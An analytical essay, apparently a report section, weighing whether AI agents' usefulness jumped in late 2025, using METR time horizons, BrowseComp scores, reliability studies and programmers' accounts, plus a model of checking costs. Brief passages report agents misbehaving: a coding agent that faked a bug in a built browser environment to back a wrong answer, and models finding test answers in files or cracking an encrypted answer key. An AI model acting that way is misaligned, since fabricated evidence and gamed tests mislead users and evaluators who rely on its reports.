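The horizons are also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is anywhere from five months behind the prediction of 381 minutes to four months ahead of it. GPT-5's interval, 117 to 480 minutes, makes the prediction uncertain too. If the two errors were independent, the margin of error would be about six months either way. It is probably smaller, because METR gave both models the same tasks, and a quirk in those tasks would affect both results. Still, a real jump worth two or three months of progress could easily go unnoticed in these data.

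An earlier version of METR's test did suggest a jump. On its 170 tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes. At the doubling time estimated then, 165 days, Opus 4.5 would have reached 218 minutes, so it was about two months ahead of the trend. METR then removed faulty tasks, corrected others and added 73, for a total of 228. The apparent jump disappeared because GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%.

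Results can change considerably even without new tasks. When METR switched evaluation software but kept the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes. That increase equals almost two months of progress at the 131-day doubling time, although METR found no statistically significant difference in the model's task scores. The results are also weaker for long tasks, because only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

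In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The correction is too small to make Opus 4.5's gain over GPT-5 a jump. Even if it had lowered GPT-5's estimate by the full 20% and left Opus 4.5's unchanged, Opus 4.5 would be only nine days ahead of the trend.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into a Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose by 4.2 points between 7 October and 11 December 2025. At the usual rate of about 15 points a year, it would have risen by 2.7, so it was a little over a month ahead of the trend. That lead is small, and a single release can decide the result over such a short period. From August 2025 to September 2026, the index rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, which is close to its usual rate.

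### Why any trend looks like steps

Even steady progress reaches users in steps, one release at a time. If horizons double every 131 days and a company releases a model every six months, each release multiplies the horizon by about 2.6. Just before a release, users have a model that is six months behind the trend, and they catch up when the new one comes out.

Someone who switched directly from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 would have seen the horizon rise from 101 to 320 minutes in one day. By the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the chance of completing a two-hour task would have risen from 46% to 68%. The releases were six months apart, and the trend predicted a horizon of 270 minutes by the second, so most of the gain was ordinary progress that the user received all at once.

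A fair test therefore has to compare releases by date. It should also include other companies' models, because one company's model can look like a breakthrough when it only catches up with a competitor's.

### A faster trend, and a possible jump in early 2026

A trend can speed up without any single result standing out. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. METR's original report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but according to the post, it had only six data points to support this. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

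The size of this acceleration also depends on the tasks. When METR revised its task set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the newest models' estimates rose. This cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so some of the change comes from the different mix of tasks.

The results from early 2026 look more like a jump than those from late 2025. METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. The 131-day doubling time, applied from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, would give about eight hours, so Opus 4.6 was between two and three months ahead of the trend. If the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the lead would be about four months.

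That is still within the margin of error, and few of METR's tasks are long enough to measure such an agent well. Later results can't settle the question, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Even if there was a jump in February, it couldn't explain why users felt one in December.

### The BrowseComp record

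BrowseComp has the longest record for web research. Li and colleagues list a score of 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research when the test came out in April 2025. The table gives later record scores for single-agent systems, which Steel.dev collected from developers' reports.

| Date | System | Score | Questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Deep Research | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | 22.1% |
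| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 14.1% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 8.5% |

Whether February's result was a jump depends on the shape of the trend. From April to December 2025, the record score rose by about 3.3 points a month. A straight line at that rate predicts 85.4% in February, almost exactly what Gemini 3.1 Pro scored. But a straight line would soon pass 100%, so it may be better to track the share of questions failed. That share halved about every seven months in 2025, which predicts 82.3% in February. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more than two months ahead of the trend.

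Neither trend is well established, because each comes from two scores by different systems. After April 2026 the record hardly moved. The last two gains are too small to mean much, because a score near 91% on 1,266 questions has a 95% margin of about 1.6 points either way from chance alone. Scores for the same model also vary between testers. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.4% in OpenAI's comparison and 88.0% in one by Thinking Machines, another AI company.

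The models that most people use changed more sharply than the record shows. GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 90.1%, costs $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% and costs a sixth as much.

| Company | Scores in order of release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 82.7%; GPT-5.5: 84.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 90.4%; GPT-6 Astra: 91.5% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 83.7%; Opus 4.7: 79.3%; Opus 4.8: 84.3%; Opus 5: 90.8% |

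Both companies made their largest gain in July 2026, when each company's new model failed about 40% fewer questions than its predecessor. Anthropic's Opus models showed no clear progress from February to May, then gained 6.5 points in two months. Over the same summer, the industry's record rose by about one point. The main change in July was a lower price for scores above 90%, since Opus 5 costs at most a sixth as much per token as GPT-5.5 Pro. The settings varied between releases, so part of each company's gain may come from the scaffold.

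Models can also become more efficient without a matching rise in score. Claude Mythos Preview scored only about three points higher than Opus 4.6 but used 4.9 times fewer tokens.

Leaked answers explain very little of the rise. Anthropic found them in 11 of 1,266 questions (0.87%) when Opus 4.6 ran with several agents, and in 0.24% when it ran with one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. Removing every affected answer would lower the multi-agent score by less than a point, while the record rose by 40 points. Recall is a larger concern, because models in *LiveBrowseComp* could answer many of the questions without searching.

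### Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy

An agent's average score can rise a lot while the agent remains hard to depend on. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes airline bookings while following the company's rules. The researchers dropped 24 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks because they contained errors.

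The researchers used twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a Brier score that combines the two.
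- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this does.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Over the two years, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench but hardly any on GAIA, which is closer to web research. In the results published in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable.

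Newer models did improve on some aspects of reliability: they judged their overall success rate better and broke fewer rules. But on GAIA they hadn't become noticeably better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse at it. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.54 on this measure, where 0.5 is no better than chance, so a user who knew roughly how many of its answers were wrong would have little help finding them.

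Reworded requests also remained a problem for agents. On τ-bench, an agent that slightly misreads a reworded request still has only a few valid actions to choose from, but on GAIA it may start a completely different search, and later steps build on the mistake.

Outcome consistency for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds gets 1, and so does one that always fails. One success in five runs and four in five both give 0.36, so an agent can become four times as likely to finish a task without any gain in consistency. The least accurate agent in the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent that is right 71.1% of the time. The measure is reasonable if the aim is to predict what an agent will do, but it isn't the same as the chance that all five runs succeed.

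The predictability score is biased in the other direction. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy, so any gain in its accuracy also counts as a gain in reliability. Part of the small improvement may therefore come from accuracy.

In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier, 14-model version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons why they could be wrong. One is that their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they chose them before running the experiments. Another is that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy when an agent works alone and mistakes have serious consequences, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

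They also concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster. If the straight-line trend continued, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. By that logic, the remaining shortfall from perfect reliability is a better measure of progress than the points gained, and it shows a smaller gap between progress in reliability and in accuracy. Between the least and the most reliable agents in the tracker, the shortfall in reliability fell by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the error rate fell by 70%.

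The study covers two tests with one scaffold each, and 26 tasks is a very small sample. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. The researchers also had to fix two problems in their own work. Their first formula gave an outcome consistency of zero to every task on which the runs didn't all agree, and some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file or on public copies of the test. After both fixes, reliability still improved much less than accuracy.

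### Crashing waves or a rising tide

Tests like METR's and BrowseComp cover narrow kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech looked for abrupt gains across the whole economy. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow group of tasks. In a rising tide, it gradually gets better at almost everything.

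The researchers started from a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. They kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time, and had GPT-5 write realistic examples of them. They then collected over 60,000 ratings of answers written by 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The answers covered examples of 6,648 tasks. The raters had worked in the relevant occupation and didn't know that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits.

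Models met that standard 60% of the time, and longer tasks were only slightly harder. When a task took a person ten times as long, the success rate fell from 60% to about 53%. With the steeper slope that the researchers found in METR's data, it would fall to about 34%. A steep slope favours crashing waves because a better model improves results most on tasks around a certain length, whereas a flat slope spreads the same improvement over tasks of all lengths.

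Progress over time was also gradual. Leading models succeeded on about 60% of 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and on more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The other common measure, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate, doubled every 2.7 months, which makes progress look much faster. But when length hardly affects success, even a tiny improvement lets a model handle much longer tasks at the same success rate, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate.

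They considered several explanations for the difference from METR's results. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data barely changed its slope. Errors in the raters' estimates of task length could explain the difference only if they were implausibly large, with a typical estimate wrong by a factor of 5.5. The flat slope also didn't come from combining many models, since the slopes for single models were mostly flat too. They think the kind of task probably matters more, because METR's tasks tend to have one right result, while much office work can have several acceptable ones.

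The main objection is that these aren't long agent tasks. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the model replied once, in at most 700 words, without searching, opening files or asking anyone. A person might need two days for such a task because they have to find that information first. The model also didn't have to carry out a chain of actions in which an early mistake could ruin the later ones. The researchers' own mathematical model predicts a flat slope when longer tasks don't contain many more steps that depend on each other.

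Because of this objection, the study can't rule out jumps in web research agents. It is still good evidence that the quality of single answers rose gradually across many kinds of work. That gradual rise is compatible with steep gains in longer tasks, where errors compound.

The study could also have missed jumps on single tasks. Raters judged at most two examples of each task, with answers from five models for each example. That is enough to estimate an average over thousands of tasks, but not to see when a given task went from failure to success. The average would also smooth out such jumps.

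The researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, but they call this an upper bound because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens cautions that a success rate doesn't mean companies can or should automate the same share of tasks today. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so the study can't show whether the quality of single answers jumped in the months when users said agents had begun to work.

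## Why can usefulness change abruptly when capability does not?

The benchmark records show no clear break in late 2025, yet some programmers changed how they worked within weeks. One explanation is that an agent saves no time until its work is good enough to be worth checking, and a small improvement can take it past that point.

### The price of checking

Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes and checking an agent's attempt takes ten. If the attempt is good, the person saves 50 minutes. If it isn't, they have lost ten minutes and still have the job to do. Let s be the chance that the agent succeeds, c the time spent instructing and checking it, and M the time the person needs to do the job alone. Trying the agent first costs c + (1 − s) × M minutes on average, which is less than M when

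s × M > c

Here the agent needs a success rate above one in six, or about 17%. That threshold falls to 5% if checking takes three minutes and rises to 75% if it takes 45 minutes. Two people can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same agent is useful, and each can be right about their own work.

Mistakes that nobody catches also do harm. In *It's time to be right*, a talk about his work on agents at Amazon's cloud division, Brooker sorts agents by how often they make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. Almost nobody wants an agent that makes frequent, serious mistakes. Frequent but minor mistakes are tolerable in one-off scripts or a summary of an email about a football league. If mistakes are rare but serious, only experts who can review and debug the agent's work can use it. Brooker expects mistakes to limit the market for agents more than a lack of capability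 will.

The user must then also decide when to stop checking. Suppose an unnoticed failure wastes 200 more minutes than one caught in time. Skipping the ten-minute check then saves time on average once the agent succeeds on more than 95% of tasks. If an unnoticed failure wastes 2,000 more minutes, the success rate has to exceed 99.5%.

### Several steps with one check

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) turns this trade-off into an economic model. A firm has to complete a series of steps in order. A worker can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the output. The worker can also let AI do several steps in a row, which the economists call an AI chain, and check only the last output.

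The worker reruns the chain until it succeeds. If one check takes t minutes and the AI gets the steps right with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Checking a chain of steps takes the same time regardless of its length. Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely, but giving that step back to the worker interrupts the chain and may require another check.

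AI may therefore end up doing steps that a person does better. In one of the paper's examples, the first of three steps takes a worker 25 minutes, and AI gets it right 95% of the time. The second takes the worker six minutes, and AI gets it right 30% of the time. The third takes the worker eight minutes to do or four to check, and AI gets it right 90% of the time. If each step is assigned separately to minimize human time, the worker does the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Letting AI do all three takes 15.6 minutes of the worker's time, even though AI usually fails at the second step.

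The order of the steps matters too. In another example, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If the two it does well are next to each other, AI does both with a single check, but using no AI is cheapest when the other two steps separate them.

### Where the division of work switches

Suppose a job has four steps that would each take a person 15 minutes. If an agent does the job instead, the person can check only the finished result, which takes ten minutes, and reruns the agent until it succeeds. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, this takes an average of 10/p⁴ minutes of the person's time.

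| Step accuracy | Person does everything | Agent does everything | Time saved by choosing the cheaper way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 160 minutes | None |
| 55% | 60 minutes | 109 minutes | None |
| 60% | 60 minutes | 77 minutes | None |
| 65% | 60 minutes | 56 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 70% | 60 minutes | 42 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 24 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |

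When the agent's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 60%, the agent improves a great deal, but the person gains nothing because doing the four-step job by hand is still faster than checking the agent's attempts. At about 64%, the agent needs an average of six attempts per job, and checking them takes an hour, the same as doing the job by hand. The person then switches from doing all four steps to doing none, and spends the hour checking instead.

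The total time stays at 60 minutes up to this point, then begins to fall without a jump. One more percentage point of step accuracy saves nothing below the switch, between three and four minutes just above it, and about 40 seconds at 90%. Demirer, Horton and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call the points where the optimal arrangement changes reorganization thresholds, and show that the benefit of further improvement usually jumps at each threshold and then shrinks until the next.

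A person who doesn't notice the break-even point may not reconsider until a new model comes out. If that release raises step accuracy from 60% to 80%, they go in one day from saving nothing to saving 36 minutes per job.

Delegating starts to save time at a lower accuracy if the person can check the work halfway. With a ten-minute check after every two steps, delegating takes 20/p² minutes, or 56 minutes at 60% accuracy. It then saves time once accuracy reaches about 58%, and above about 71% it is faster to skip the middle check.

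Rerunning helps less in practice than in the example because agents often fail the same task every time. The agent based on GPT-5 did so on about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks. A person who tries the agent once and does the job by hand if it fails still saves time only above 64% step accuracy, but saves less. At 80% step accuracy, the job takes 45 minutes on average, compared with 24 with rerunning.

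### Do people hand over neighbouring steps?

To test the model, Demirer, Horton and colleagues took about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to infer which of these tasks people did with AI. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had the language model GPT-5-mini put them in a plausible order. They also used 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

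Tasks done with AI tended to be next to each other. Runs of them averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the task order at random. Because both averages are below 1.5, most runs must have been a single task.

A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before it did, and the same held for the task just after. Some of that difference arises because certain occupations use AI more for all their tasks. In a comparison of similar tasks in different occupations, the difference fell to four or five points, and whether tasks two places away involved AI made no measurable difference.

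Business processes also used AI for a smaller share of their steps when the tasks suited to AI were scattered. The researchers couldn't detect this effect in the occupations, perhaps because the language model's ordering was too rough.

These are correlations, and people may use AI for neighbouring tasks because those tasks involve the same documents, however much effort checking takes. The data are also a single snapshot, so they can't show anyone switching as AI improved. They support the idea that people hand neighbouring steps to AI together, but the thresholds remain a prediction.

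### What programmers reported

In October 2025, Karpathy said of agents that "they just don't work". In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, according to The Decoder, and in December he wrote about 20% by hand and left 80% to agents. In a February post that Willison (2026) quotes, he attributed the change to the models' higher quality and their "long-term coherence and tenacity".

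The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* includes his example of a dashboard for analysing video. An agent built it in 30 minutes, and he estimated that three months earlier it would have taken him a weekend. Such a job suits an agent well because a dashboard that takes days to build by hand can be tested in minutes.

By Karpathy's account, the agents had become good enough to be worth supervising, though he didn't consider them reliable. He still found subtle errors in their reasoning and saw them build on wrong assumptions without checking. He advised anyone with important code to watch them closely.

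The programmer Simon Willison dates the change to November. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) describes coding agents going from "often-work to mostly-work", so that he could use them daily without spending most of his time fixing mistakes. On 4 January, Willison (2026) had written that models sometimes get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", which is close to the argument about the effort of checking. Fowler (2026) quotes this remark in *November Inflection* and recalls that he last wrote code by hand some time in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming.

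Others had begun to rely on agents sooner. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent in mid-2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. The agent named several wrong changes, then produced a video that seemed to prove its last answer. When Luu repeated the test by hand, he found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. He still used agents more and more after that, and by his account was using them heavily by mid to late 2025.

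Luu's way of checking code may explain why he put up with this. He spent ten years at Centaur, a chip company that didn't review code by default. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock, and the company shipped fewer than one significant visible bug a year. He is comfortable releasing an agent's code without human review if the tests are good enough. Someone who has to read every line needs a much better agent before delegating is worthwhile.

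### How far to trust such accounts

Karpathy can reliably report how much code he writes by hand, but he and the others are less able to judge how much time they save. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, which Dubach summarises on his blog, 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

Memories of dates are also unreliable. Willison, in his January post, and Fowler both count GPT-5.2 among the November models, but OpenAI released it in December. Luu says in one passage that he has used AI heavily since November, and in another that he used it heavily earlier in the year.

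The Christmas holidays also complicate the timing. Willison recalls that he and many other programmers used the break to try the new agents, so some may have discovered in December what they could have discovered months earlier. He also got carried away. One of his projects was a slow, buggy version of JavaScript written in Python, which he admits nobody needed, and he has since abandoned quite a few others. The accounts are not fully independent, since programmers read each other's posts. Programmers who noticed no change also had less reason to write about it.

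When METR (2026) ran a newer experiment, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers gained the most from AI, the measured speed-up would be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and its time records were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. It considers the results an unreliable guide to the current effect, although it thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. The refusals show that developers' habits had changed, but not that they had become faster.

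### More code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted an AI tool with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters now use AI privately.

Code-completion tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

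The researchers think the human stages that follow, such as reviewing code and preparing a release, hold back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code and human review count equally in producing a release, then at this elasticity doubling the code while review stays fixed raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

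The effect is weaker still among people who use software. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

The same study contains some of the best evidence that users did experience a jump. It followed developers who had adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The agent's effect on their commits fell from an early peak and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Because the study followed the same people throughout, new users can't explain the rise. The data end in December, about four weeks after Opus 4.5's release, so they can't show how long the rise lasted.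 Commits depend on how much work people give the agent as well as on how good it is, so the rise could come from new habits, a better model or both.

Other usage data suggest a slower change. Anthropic tracked how long Claude Code worked before handing control back to the user. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests people's trust grew gradually, although a changing mix of users could also have smoothed it.

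Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, worked with a University of Chicago economist to study developers at 500 companies. Melas-Kyriazi reported for Cursor that AI messages per user rose 44% over the eight months to March 2026, which is substantial but much less dramatic than Karpathy's reversal.

Checking habits may have changed more suddenly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of developers using Cursor who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in one month, at about the time Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out. This would fit the second decision, to stop checking, which should come later than the decision to delegate. But the figures cover only one company's customers, and a change in the product's settings could produce a similar jump.

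### How separate switches become a smooth curve

Even if every user switched abruptly, total use could grow steadily, because people may switch at different levels of accuracy. In the four-step example, the step accuracy at which a person switches depends on how long the check takes them.

| Time for one check | Step accuracy at which delegating pays |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 43% |
| 5 minutes | 54% |
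| 10 minutes | 64% |
| 20 minutes | 76% |
| 30 minutes | 84% |
| 45 minutes | 93% |

If users' checking times were spread evenly between zero and 60 minutes, the share who delegate would equal the agent's task success rate, p⁴. That share would be 18% at 65% step accuracy, 41% at 80% and 66% at 90%. It would rise gradually even though each user switches abruptly, because users with different checking times would switch at different accuracies.

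People with similar work would start delegating at almost the same time. If all their checks take between 8 and 12 minutes, nobody delegates at 60% step accuracy and everybody does at 67%. Programmers who use the same tools and follow the same news could be such a group. A survey of the whole economy would average them with lawyers, nurses and accountants, who have different thresholds. A sudden change among programmers is therefore compatible with slow growth in the economy as a whole, and with the gradual gains in the MIT study of office tasks.

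Whether a developer feels a jump also depends on their mix of work. Karpathy's 80% may include many small tasks that crossed their thresholds at about the same time, while he kept the ones that were hard to check. A developer with a wider mix would hand tasks over one after another and might never feel a jump.

### Is web research worth checking?

Programmers can check code by running it, an advantage that researchers often lack. How soon delegating web research becomes worthwhile depends heavily on the question.

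A person needed eight minutes to find the acne trial's enrolment figure. Opening the record an agent cites and comparing the dates might take one minute, so asking the agent saves time on average if it is right more than one time in eight. AutoGPT's 14.4% on GAIA's easiest questions in 2023 would have been just enough, if it cited its source and took no effort to set up. The time saved can be larger for BrowseComp's questions, which are hard to answer and mostly easy to check.

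A report that no such trial exists is much harder to check, because the user has to repeat the search. Checking then takes as long as doing the work, so by the rule s × M > c even a perfect agent saves no time unless the user trusts it. The same problem affects any list that has to be complete. Checking can take a long time even when the answer is known, as annotators found when they looked for evidence behind BrowseComp's reference answers.

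Long reports are different again, because users can correct a wrong claim without rerunning the whole job. Imagine a report that contains 30 claims and would take a person three hours to research and write. Checking each claim takes two minutes, and correcting a wrong one takes ten.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Checking | Repairing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
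| 10% | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 5% | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 0% | 60 minutes | 0 minutes | 60 minutes |

Here the time the user spends falls linearly as errors become rarer, without the steepness of p⁴. Checking still takes an hour even when every claim is right. The largest remaining saving comes when the user stops checking, which can happen suddenly.

Spot checks take less time than checking every claim, but they easily miss errors. If three of the 30 claims are wrong and the user checks five at random, there is a 57% chance that all five are right. The agent's own confidence may not help the user choose which claims to check. On GAIA, the confidence of the most accurate agent in Princeton's reliability tracker barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

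A user who stops checking an agent's work also loses a way to find out whether stopping was a mistake. Errors in code often show up when a program crashes or a test fails, but a wrong enrolment figure in a report may never cause a visible problem. People could therefore suddenly start relying on a research agent that isn't accurate enough to be trusted.
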